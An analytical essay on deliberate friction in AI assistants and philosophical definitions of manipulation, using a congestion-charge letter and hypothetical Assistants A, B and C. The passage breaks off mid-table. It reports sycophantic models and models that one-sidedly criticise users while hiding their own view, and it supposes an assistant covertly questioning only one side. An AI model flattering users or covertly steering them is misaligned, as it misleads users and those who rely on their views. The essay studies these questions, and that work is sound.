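# When AI Assistants Challenge Their Users: Telling Legitimate Belief Change from Manipulation

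## What deliberate friction is and why it raises the question of manipulation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally answer a request at once, in the form the user asked for. Some designers now deliberately add obstacles, such as having the assistant make the user wait, ask for the user's own view first, raise an objection, or decline to give a finished answer. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, call this friction. Here the term covers anything an assistant deliberately adds that makes a user stop, explain, wait or face a challenge before going on. Designers hope friction makes users think more carefully. It can also change what users believe, so it concerns philosophers of manipulation as well as designers.

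Suppose Lena's town plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. She opposes it and asks an assistant to help her write a letter to the council. Assistant A asks every user who writes about the charge, for or against, what would change their mind. Assistant B asks only opponents the same question, in the same words, and gives supporters their letter straight away.

B's question contains no falsehood and no pressure, and answering it may well improve Lena's letter. Her conversation with B could match her conversation with A word for word. The difference is visible only when we compare users. Suppose one in ten people who face the question soften or abandon their letter. Both camps lose a few firm letters with A, but only the opponents do with B, which leads a council that counts letters to think the charge more popular than it is.

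B may therefore be steering, which means moving people toward a conclusion chosen in advance, regardless of whether the conclusion is true or the method is manipulative. B is steering if its maker wanted support for the charge. If the pattern is an accident of training, B isn't steering, because nobody chose the conclusion, but the letters still shift.

A belief shift is the difference between a person's stated belief before an interaction and after it. If Lena's support for the charge goes from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, her belief has shifted by two points, but that figure doesn't explain why. Rational persuasion is trying to change someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, as an assistant would if it showed Lena traffic counts from a similar town and gave the source. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to form beliefs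 by their own reasoning. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe a closely related concept, epistemic agency, which in its narrow sense involves reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs. Epistemic autonomy also includes standing because a person who secretly selects which doubts reach Lena may wrong her even if her ability to reason stays intact. Whether this would also be manipulation, roughly influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning, depends on a definition that philosophers dispute.

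### Five kinds of friction

Researchers already classify friction in several ways. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reviewed 73 designs from 24 papers and found that most of them demanded a contribution from the user, restricted access to the output, or reshaped it. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, classified moves within a dialogue, such as pausing, probing and revealing an assumption. Both schemes describe the form friction takes, but to judge whether it steers users, it helps more to ask whether it acts on how they think or on what they conclude.

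| Kind of friction | What Lena meets | What it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | The draft appears after a minute's wait | How she thinks |
| Request for her own reasoning | She must write down her main objection before the assistant drafts anything | How she thinks, with some spillover into what she concludes |
| Open question | "What would change your mind?" | How she thinks, though the question directs her attention |
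| Counterargument | "Charges have cut traffic in other cities" | What she concludes |
| Refusal to give the answer | The assistant will discuss the letter but not write it | How she thinks, unless it withholds relevant facts |

A delay has no content, so it cannot favour a side unless the assistant imposes it on one side only. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect and rely less on AI. Whether a delay helps may also depend on how much time people have. In research reviewed in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), early access to an AI supported critical thinking when people were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. Waiting can also annoy people. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short paragraphs with six different friction chatbots, with an ordinary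 chatbot, and alone. One of the six hid its output every 15 seconds. One participant called that a waste of time, and another became preoccupied with the sudden loss of information instead of developing ideas.

Asking users for their own reasoning ties the effort more closely to the task. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes two systems, ArtBot and Privy, that required users to contribute their own thoughts before getting more help. There is some evidence that this kind of friction, which seems to affect only how people think, can also change what they conclude. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans on three disputed policies, including police use of live facial recognition. One group spent seven minutes writing about their view, what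 they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might argue. They ended up with slightly more extreme positions than a group that had watched an irrelevant video. The effect was small (0.14 standard deviations) and the analysis exploratory, so it does not prove much, but it fits an older worry that people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already think.

The closest real counterpart to Assistant A comes from the same experiment. A third group spent the seven minutes with a chatbot instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or try to make the user less extreme. It mostly asked open questions, such as how the policy would work in practice, though it could also introduce a competing consideration. In this group, 30.1% of participants changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone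 and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The share who switched between being for, neutral or against was 13.8%, about twice that in either of the other groups.

So a neutral questioner does produce belief shifts, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could come from constructive reflection or from undesirable steering by the AI. They take reassurance from finding that total movement was about the same in all conditions after everyone had gone on to discuss the policy in groups of three. This is only partly reassuring, because beliefs can move by the same amount in different directions. They also report that the direction of change did not differ between conditions, which is better evidence. But both comparisons cover the whole session, including the group discussion, so neither can isolate the effect of the seven minutes with the chatbot.

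When an assistant offers counterarguments, it supplies content relevant to the conclusion, usually to influence it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, some after a chat with an AI. Choices moved further from people's initial leanings when the AI voiced a greater share of opposing arguments. This is a correlation across conversations, but it is what we would expect if the arguments influenced people's choices. Influencing users this way is not underhand, provided that they can check the arguments. Vague challenges do worse than arguments users can check. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), an advisory style that raised alternatives and questions without grounding them in anything increased frustration and time on task, with no significant gain in accuracy.

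An assistant that refuses to give the answer leaves more of the work to the user. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots replied only with Socratic questions. Users' sense of owning their text, on a five-point scale, was 2.25 points higher than with the ordinary chatbot, which averaged 2.00. Their recall of what they had written, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 higher than the ordinary chatbot's 0.38. The task also took about three minutes longer, up from just over three. One participant already knew what to argue, wanted information to support it, and found the continued questioning frustrating. Lena could be in that position. An assistant can refuse to write her prose without influencing her conclusion, but if it won't tell her how much revenue the council expects, it withholds a fact she needs, and its choice of which facts to withhold can sway her toward either side. Li and colleagues' chatbot,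 which had no web access, responded to such requests by inviting users to look the fact up themselves.

These kinds of friction overlap in practice. Asking a Socratic question is also a way of refusing to answer, and a pointed question can contain a counterargument. None of the five is used only by people with educational aims. İnan and colleagues looked for friction in existing collections of dialogue, including PersuasionForGood, in which one person tries to get another to donate to charity. They found that the personal questions persuaders asked were almost inherently a form of friction. They define positive friction as moves that slow an interaction to yield a good long-term result, and they accept that users may find it unwelcome. Their definition doesn't specify who decides what counts as a good result.

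### Why designers want it

The main reason for deliberate friction is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than be accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a commercial model with no special instructions and found that its answers matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the model's final answer was correct on 59.6% of questions. Instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%.

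That instruction amounts to adding friction, and people did not like the result. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the assistant. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and users trusted it less than the unmodified model. The experiment cannot separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of a cooler tone. Either way, a company that tunes its assistant to user ratings has a reason to remove friction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts were less willing to repair the relationship, yet trusted the advice more and said they were more likely to use the assistant again.

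Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet users' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it, and keep the information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, so flattery is not harmless. Most of the tasks were economic decisions, such as dividing money or allocating a portfolio, which are quite different from a letter about a local controversy. Still, the result suggests that uncorrected errors and unexamined beliefs are stronger reasons for friction than polarisation is.

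*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for the second of these, in which people hand over to an AI the work of forming or keeping a belief, and so adopt its beliefs without examining them. The paper gives three conditions: the person adopts the belief because of what the AI said, then reasons or acts on it, and the belief persists, guiding later thought in other settings. Lena would meet all three if she had no view of the charge, asked an assistant whether it was justified, repeated the verdict to her neighbours and still held it at the next election. If she had asked for the arguments on both sides and made up her own mind, she would only have delegated the research.

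Friction should keep people on the delegating side of that line, because it interrupts them when they are about to accept a claim. But the first condition concerns what caused the belief, and Guingrich and colleagues stress that it can hold even when people feel they have thought for themselves. They also allow for "assisted" offloading, which happens through back-and-forth exchange. An assistant could therefore plant a belief by asking questions, and the user might defend it more firmly because they had worked it out. So far this argument is conceptual and relies on invented examples, and Guingrich and colleagues leave the size of the effect as an open empirical question.

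### The choice of what to challenge

If an assistant never challenges Lena, her errors stay in the letter. If she has the daily fee wrong, the council will read the wrong figure, however well written the letter is. But an assistant that challenges her has to choose which claims to question, because even a short letter rests on many claims about traffic, shopkeepers, bus services and fairness, and nobody would read an objection to each of them. Whoever or whatever makes that choice influences what Lena concludes, even if every objection is sound.

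There is evidence that current models select one-sidedly without being asked to. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. It first forced each model to pick a side, then opened fresh conversations in which a user leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards the model's side. This is the same pattern as Assistant B's, except that the models used criticism instead of questions. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

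The figures pool five subject areas, and models pushed their own side least on public policy, so the gap for a congestion charge is probably smaller. Other AI models scored the conversations, which were single exchanges built from one template. The response also depends heavily on how Lena words her request. All six models argued for a given side at nearly full strength when simply asked to, whichever side they had picked themselves. Lena would get a forceful letter if she asked for one, but might get a case for the charge if she asked for help deciding.

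Assistant A avoids this fault by treating everyone alike, but the same treatment can affect people differently. For example, if the council has sent every household a leaflet supporting the charge, supporters will have a ready answer to A's question, while opponents will have to improvise.

Another response is to let users request friction themselves. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes a tool that lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". In The Scholarly Kitchen in 2026, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou advise researchers to ask an assistant for the strongest case against their own interpretation and for the evidence that would change the conclusion. If Lena does this, she has at least consented to a challenge. But the assistant still chooses which case to present as the strongest, and she can't easily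 tell whether it would have challenged a supporter as hard.

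## What makes an influence manipulative

Defining manipulation as influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning is too broad. People dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns show pictures of diseased lungs to smokers who already know the risks. Neither offers an argument, yet few people would call either manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) uses examples like these against broad definitions and reviews several narrower ones. These lead to different verdicts on Assistant B, which asks opponents of the congestion charge, but not supporters, what would change their mind. Assume for now that B's maker favours the charge and built B this way to win people over.

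Calling something manipulative usually implies blame, but most philosophers try to define manipulation without making blame part of the definition. Allen Wood argues for this approach on the grounds that we often explain what is wrong with an influence by calling it manipulative (discussed in Jongepier and Klenk, *Online manipulation*, 2022). If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", that would explain very little.

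### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

Some manipulation seems to work through a person's reasoning, although many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses it. The clearest case of bypassing would be subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where an unnoticed "Drink Coke" sends the audience out to buy a Coke, but very little else works like that. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters. He plausibly manipulates them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to support him.

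Defenders of the view can broaden it to say that manipulators either bypass reasoning or subvert it, as officials do when they frighten the public before pushing a security law. Even then, neither assistant would be manipulating Lena, because she has to think to answer "What would change your mind?" and nothing in the question makes her think badly. Friction is a hard case because designers add it to engage reasoning, so anyone who looks for bypassed or subverted reasoning will usually approve of it.

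*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition accounts well for manipulation through framing. A doctor who wants a patient to decline a treatment can truthfully say that 10% of patients die instead of that 90% survive, and the patient won't notice that the wording influenced their decision.

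The definition also separates A from B, at least if we treat the influence on Lena as B's rule for deciding who gets the question, rather than the question itself. Lena can see the question, but she can't see that B never puts it to supporters unless she reads their conversations. A has no such hidden rule. In a later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the same three philosophers add that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The case against B is weaker on this point, because being open to a fair question is hardly a flaw in how Lena decides.

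In Alan Strudler's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. We can apply this test by asking whether Lena would still soften her letter if B told her that supporters don't get the same question. If she would, because the question made her notice a real gap in her case, the secrecy made no difference. If she would dismiss the question, B's effect depended on the secrecy, and Strudler would call it manipulation.

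The usual objection to hidden-influence views is that much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Jongepier and Klenk add that we complain about manipulative adverts we have already spotted, which would be a mistake if manipulation were hidden by definition. Some defenders reply that nagging and guilt trips are mild coercion rather than manipulation. That saves the definition, but it then excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

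### Good reasons chosen for their effect

Gorin argues that someone can manipulate you using only good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose a friend plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and, to win your trust, spends the time giving you sensible advice and making true, easily checked claims. The friend then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Or suppose a politician cares only about global warming, knows she can't win on it, and campaigns on whatever policies poll best, which may even be the right ones. In both cases people reason well from good reasons to sensible conclusions. Gorin thinks they were still manipulated, because the influencer cared only that the reasons had the intended effect.

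The first verdict is open to dispute, because the friend may only have been preparing to manipulate you and, by luck, never did. The politician's case is harder to dispute, and it is close to B's. If B's maker chose the question because it reduces the number of letters from opponents, and would have chosen a misleading question if that reduced the number faster, then Gorin's reasoning applies to B even though the question is a good one. It would also apply to A if A's designers were equally indifferent, but A's even-handedness makes that less likely.

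In later work Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo similarly says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. But B seems to be manipulative under Gorin's definition and not under Renzo's. The question helps Lena respond to the reasons for and against the charge. Unless B's maker knows that the charge would be bad for her, he isn't trying to make her respond badly to her reasons. He wants her to change her mind, and he is happy for her to do it by thinking.

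Both definitions also leave it unclear whether the reasons that count are the ones Lena would give now, the ones she would give if she knew more, or whatever is in fact best for her. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from an AI alignment forum, raises the deeper problem that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, which makes it hard to find a principled line between counsel that changes them and manipulation that does. If B's question leads Lena to care less about parking and more about clean air, whether it helped her depends on whether we judge it by her old goals or her new ones.

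### Trickery and induced self-doubt

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's attitudes fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Claudia Mills made a related point about arguments, that a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill added that the result typically goes against the target's interests. The standard example is Iago in *Othello*, who plants a false belief and a murderous jealousy in a man who trusts him.

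Noggle's ideals also cover attention, which falls short when people dwell on something that matters less to their choice. This applies to friction because a question works largely by directing attention. B's maker is tricking Lena by his own standards if he thinks her doubts are trivial and hopes she will brood on them anyway, but not if he believes they deserve more thought than she has given them. Two companies could therefore release identical assistants, and only one company would be manipulating people.

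Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer can't ignore whether the influencer's standards are valid. A campaigner might sincerely believe that drivers ought to feel deeply ashamed, and build an assistant to shame them. Lena's shame would be fitting by the campaigner's own ideals, so on such an account the assistant would not be tricking her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, avoid this problem by asking whether the mental state is in fact faulty. We then don't need to know what the assistant's maker believes, but someone has to decide how much doubt about a congestion charge is correct.

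Trickery accounts are most useful when friction makes people doubt themselves without cause. Suppose Lena, who has driven a delivery van around town for twenty years, is writing a letter, and an assistant asks after each sentence whether she is sure. Each question is innocent, but in ordinary conversation people seldom ask ten times about things you have got right, so she may reasonably infer that her judgment is poor and leave the letter to the assistant. She has learned something if her claims were wrong, but if they were right, she now has a false belief about her own reliability. A bypass theorist would miss this because Lena reasoned her way to the false belief.

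This resembles gaslighting. Jongepier and Klenk quote Kate Abramson's definition of gaslighting as a strategy "aimed at getting another not to take herself seriously as an interlocutor". That aim may be missing here, since a designer who puts "Are you sure?" after every claim might only want to catch errors. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that gaslighters are effective because they know their target's vulnerabilities. An assistant that remembered Lena's earlier worries about her writing could challenge her on the same points, whether or not anyone designed it to.

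Manipulation doesn't always involve trickery either. A parent who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and just want quiet.

### Pressure and wearing down

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a different kind of case in a 1986 book on informed consent. A patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug, but takes it because the doctor has made clear that refusing will upset her. She hasn't persuaded him, and she hasn't coerced him either, because he could have refused, though it would have been awkward and difficult. On this view, manipulation is pressure that goes beyond persuasion but falls short of coercion. Iago manipulates with hardly any pressure, so this can't account for all manipulation, and most philosophers in this group claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

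A single question that Lena can ignore puts hardly any pressure on her, so A and B both seem fine. That changes if the assistant withholds the letter until she gives an answer it accepts. A would then pressure both opponents and supporters, while B would pressure only opponents. Treating both sides the same would not excuse A, because what matters on this account is how much pressure the assistant puts on each person.

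In Marcia Baron's version, manipulativeness is a character flaw, the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The opposite vice is trying too little, such as holding back when a friend is about to drive home drunk. This account fits AI assistants well, since a sycophantic assistant challenges its user too little and a relentless questioner pushes too hard. But trying too hard isn't always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. That person is overbearing but probably not manipulative. Much the same would be true of an assistant that kept raising fair objections after Lena had asked it to stop.

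It might still wear her down. Michael Cholbi uses ego depletion, the idea that resisting temptation uses up self-control, to argue that manipulators can get tired people to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Psychologists have had trouble replicating ego depletion in the laboratory, but the argument could rest on the weaker claim that people sometimes give in to make something stop. Friction creates many occasions for this. The Socratic chatbot that Chen and Gero tested roughly doubled the time people needed to write one short paragraph, and a letter to the council has several paragraphs.

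In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle has since tried to cover both pressure and trickery with one definition, the "Mistake Account", which holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. In pressure, it is an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgment. Suppose Lena closes the laptop after the assistant's sixth objection of the evening, and her letter to the council goes unsent. If she still thinks she ought to send it, her choice is akratic, and the assistant may have manipulated her. If she has decided that the letter isn't worth another half-hour, she has made no mistake and, on this account, has not been manipulated.

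Noggle's critics doubt that pressure generally works through akrasia. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the food he has cooked. Eating it may be sensible, in which case she makes no mistake, yet this looks like a clear case of manipulation.

The Mistake Account does help us see B's effect on the council, which is easy to overlook when we focus on Lena. A good question can lead Lena to a better letter, so she may make no mistake, but the council makes one when it counts the letters and concludes that the charge is more popular than it is. Iago does something similar when he leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. If B's maker wanted the council to be wrong about public opinion, it may be more accurate to say that B manipulates the council through Lena.

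### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators choose a method because it gets results and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. He considers it a mistake to look for a bad intention instead. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must use a method that reveals reasons to that person, and must choose it because it does, so that he would have chosen another method if it hadn't. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without regard for truth.

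Klenk's account covers cases that other accounts get wrong. The nagging teenager and the blackmailing husband want compliance and would use whatever method produced it. Someone who sulks without any plan can also be manipulative. The account doesn't require altruism. A marketer can put up a poster describing a medicine's actual benefits without being manipulative, even if he doesn't care about the goals of everyone who passes.

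Assistant A fails this test if its designers kept the question because it lengthens conversations, however evenly they apply it. They meet both conditions if they checked that the question helps people see considerations they had missed, and would have removed it otherwise. A company that tunes friction to user ratings or time spent, and never checks how this affects people's understanding, is the sort of influencer Klenk has in mind.

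B might not count as manipulative on Klenk's account. Its maker could sincerely want opponents to think, and be willing to drop the question if it stopped helping them. His fault is that he doesn't do the same for supporters. Whether that makes him manipulative on Klenk's account depends on whether the "method" is the question itself or the practice of asking it on one side only. Klenk says that how to tell one means of influence from another still has to be worked out, so the account doesn't yet settle B's case.

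His definition is also broad enough to imply that lovers and parents of small children frequently manipulate one another. Klenk accepts this and adds that they often do nothing wrong. Jongepier and Klenk concede that the account may differ too much from how people ordinarily talk about manipulation.

### Doing without a sharp line

Every definition so far has met a counterexample, and some philosophers conclude that there is no definition to find. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, separates the meaning of the word from the moral status of the act. On the meaning, he argues that manipulation is a cluster concept: cases resemble a set of clear examples to a greater or lesser degree, and no feature is necessary. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy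 lists the features that make the metaphor apt:

- the influencer intends to work the person in this way
- the influence operates by getting into the person's head
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects the person doesn't want
- it departs from what one would expect in the situation

B clearly has two of these features, since its rule is concealed and nobody expects a writing assistant to question only one side. It may have a third if Lena would object to there being fewer opposing letters. We can't say whether its maker thinks of opponents as mechanisms. A has almost none of the features. So B is closer to manipulation than A, which seems right, but Cohen's view doesn't give a threshold. Two reviewers who weighed the features differently could therefore reach opposite verdicts on B without either being wrong.

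Barnhill suggests naming the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem, which may be more practical for anyone who has to judge a real assistant. People can check and argue about a claim like "B questions opponents only and doesn't tell them" before they agree on what counts as manipulation. The philosophical dispute is not over. According to De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, Noggle and Cohen were due to answer each other in the journal's September 2026 issue, and four other philosophers are due to comment in March 2027.

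### Whether an assistant needs intentions to manipulate

B's pattern could also have arisen without a plan by its maker. The one-sided criticism that Pradhan and colleagues found in six models appeared without any instruction to favour a side. If B's pattern arose like that, many of the definitions seem to apply to nobody. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt, Mills's requires a manipulator who knows the reasons are bad, Renzo's requires an intention, and Gorin's requires a deliberate failure.

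Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a specific intention requirement for manipulation, that the manipulator must hold some particular intention, such as wanting the target to believe something false, from a general one, that the manipulator must only be capable of having intentions. Human cases put the specific requirement in doubt. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts and makes them feel guilty without consciously wanting to. Baron thinks that wanting your way is enough if you are reckless about how you get it. But Joan still has motives, even if they are hidden from her, and it is unclear whether an AI system has any.

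In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson address this problem with a condition that requires no intention. They propose that a behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in a certain way is part of the explanation of why it occurs. An advertising algorithm can meet this condition because it shows people adverts based on how likely they are to respond. Without the condition, a definition based only on the kind of influence would include too much. For example, a woman who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement might mistake a streak of mud for one and feel a jolt of fear. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted emotion, but it hasn't manipulated her, because it would look like a crack whoever walked past.

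If B's habit of questioning opponents of the charge is accidental, whether B is manipulative therefore depends on how training produced the habit. Suppose training rewarded conversations after which users supported the charge, and the habit emerged because it led to such conversations. Then the habit exists because it changes people's minds, and B can be manipulative. Suppose instead that the training text contained more challenges to opponents of such charges than to supporters. Then B is more like the mud. Reading the transcripts wouldn't show which case applies, because they could be identical in both. A habit that began innocently can also become manipulative if the company notices that B shifts opinion and leaves it alone for that reason, because the effect is then part of why the behaviour continues.

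Pepp and colleagues see a practical advantage in leaving intentions out, since judgments about what someone is thinking are unreliable and regulators would do better to examine influence and what sustains it. However, this makes it harder to assign blame. One compromise in the philosophical literature is to call a system manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This keeps people responsible and fits Klenk's emphasis on carelessness. It also seems the most workable position for an assistant like B, because its makers can measure which users it questions even if they never planned the pattern.

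### When manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the person who planted it, most of us would want the interrogator to do so. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On another, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and some settings cancel it completely, as with a feint in football. Baron combines the two views. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. In his book, he calls it a "lubricant" of social frictions, and his examples of manipulation include kindnesses such as quietly soothing someone's insecurities.

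Researchers disagree just as much about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds. The first, a Kantian one, is that manipulation fails to respect people's agency and dignity. The second concerns welfare, because manipulators override the choices of people who know their own lives better than the manipulators do. B's maker may understand traffic better than Lena does, but he doesn't know how the charge would affect her week. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether autonomy was lost.

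Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She holds that a manipulator does wrong only by infringing some other right. Critics ask whether such a right can always be identified. In B's case, opponents might claim a right to the same service as supporters, and townspeople might claim a right to a consultation that nobody has secretly skewed. Neither claim requires showing that B manipulated Lena. B could therefore be an assistant that nobody should release even if it meets no definition of manipulation.

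The table shows when each of the five kinds of friction would count as manipulating Lena under each account. The cluster view has no threshold, so its entries show what would bring the friction closer to manipulation.

| Account | Delay | Request for her own reasoning | Open question | Counterargument | Refusal to give the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassed or subverted reason | Only if it exhausts her | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Only if it works by alarming her | Hardly ever |
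| Hidden influence | She takes a deliberate wait for a slow server | She can't tell that only her side must do it | She can't tell that only her side gets it | She can't tell that the other side gets none | She takes unwillingness for inability |
| Failure to track reasons | The maker keeps it because people give up | The maker uses it to thin out one side | The maker would prefer a misleading question if it worked better | The maker would use any argument that worked | The maker holds back facts because they help her side |
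| Trickery | The maker gives a false excuse for it | The maker wants her to underrate her judgment | The maker wants her to dwell on a trivial doubt | The maker knows the argument is bad | The maker wants her to stay misinformed |
| Pressure | She can't skip it, and it drags on | No answer is ever good enough | It returns each time she answers | It continues until she gives in | It lasts until she changes her view |
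| Mistake Account | She gives up against her own judgment | She wrongly concludes that she has no case | She overrates a minor doubt | She ends up with a false belief | She settles for a false belief |
| Carelessness about reasons | The maker cares only about time in the app | The maker cares only about collecting her data | The maker cares only that she wavers | The maker cares only that she agrees | The maker cares only that she comes back |
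| Cluster view | Nobody tells her it is deliberate | It plays on her insecurity about writing | It is one-sided and undisclosed | It plays on her fears | It is the last thing she would expect |

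## Whether good intentions make hidden influence acceptable

Assistant B's maker wanted to win people over to the congestion charge, but many designers who add friction only want their users to think better. If the friction works, it may not seem to matter that users never agreed to it. Philosophers discuss such interference as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs or reasoning.

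### Evidence that jurors never see

The debate goes back to a 1991 paper by Alvin Goldman that uses the American jury as its main example. Courts sometimes keep true evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past misconduct, because they expect jurors to make too much of it. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's comparison of courts to parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. Goldman judges rules that withhold evidence by whether they produce more true beliefs and fewer false ones, so by his standard a jury is better off hearing less if it then reaches the right verdict more often.

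In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives a reason not to wait for consent. People are prone to bias and overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others should use reasoning aids but not why they should themselves. If the aid is optional, many of the people who need it won't use it. This is a problem for friction, since users in Naveed and Fain's experiment trusted the accuracy-first assistant less than the unmodified one and might not have chosen it.

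Juries are a poor model for assistants, though. Pritchard notes that the rules mainly benefit defendants, not jurors. A juror decides what happens to somebody else, while Lena is making up her mind about her own town. Breakey (2023) points out in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that jurors also know the rules exist. They therefore know that lawyers may be leaving things out. Some legal scholars doubt that courts are protecting jurors from themselves at all. In *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence*, Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025) reject the traditional view that evidence law tries to maximise rationality, partly through paternalism towards jurors, and argue that it pursues only minimal rationality.

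A defender of epistemic paternalism also has to explain why a better belief is worth the interference. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock considers two answers, that the belief adds to the person's well-being or that it has value as knowledge, and argues that they leave the paternalist with a dilemma. Lena's case shows the problem with the first answer, because her letter is one among many and a more accurate view of the charge may do her very little practical good.

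### Changing how people think or what they conclude

In a passage Breakey quotes, Ahlstrom-Vij writes that paternalistic measures aim to shape how people come to believe things, not what they believe. If that were always true, designers could use such measures to improve Lena's reasoning without steering her. Breakey replies that Ahlstrom-Vij's own definition doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that someone interfere with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, for their epistemic benefit. A person who hides an inconvenient fact to lead you to a true conclusion meets that definition.

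A measure that presents no argument can still be used to steer people toward a conclusion. Suppose a designer makes everyone wait a minute before sending a letter, after noticing that second thoughts about the charge mostly turn opponents into supporters. The wait affects how people think, but the designer chose it to influence what they conclude. A fair question is whether the designer would keep the wait if second thoughts began turning supporters into opponents.

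### Leaving out a true fact

Breakey uses the term rational manipulation to mean sincerely arguing for a conclusion while hiding true information that the listener would find relevant. The designers of a third imaginary assistant, C, have studied congestion charges and sincerely believe that one would be good for Lena's town. When residents ask for help with a letter, C argues for the charge using accurate figures, but it never mentions that shop takings in a nearby town fell by 6% in the year after a charge began. The designers told C to leave this figure out because they attribute the fall to a department store that closed that spring and think readers would blame the charge.

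Breakey gives five conditions. Rational manipulation requires all of them, and nothing more.

| Condition | What it requires | How C meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive aim | The persuader wants the listener to accept a particular conclusion | The designers want Lena to support the charge |
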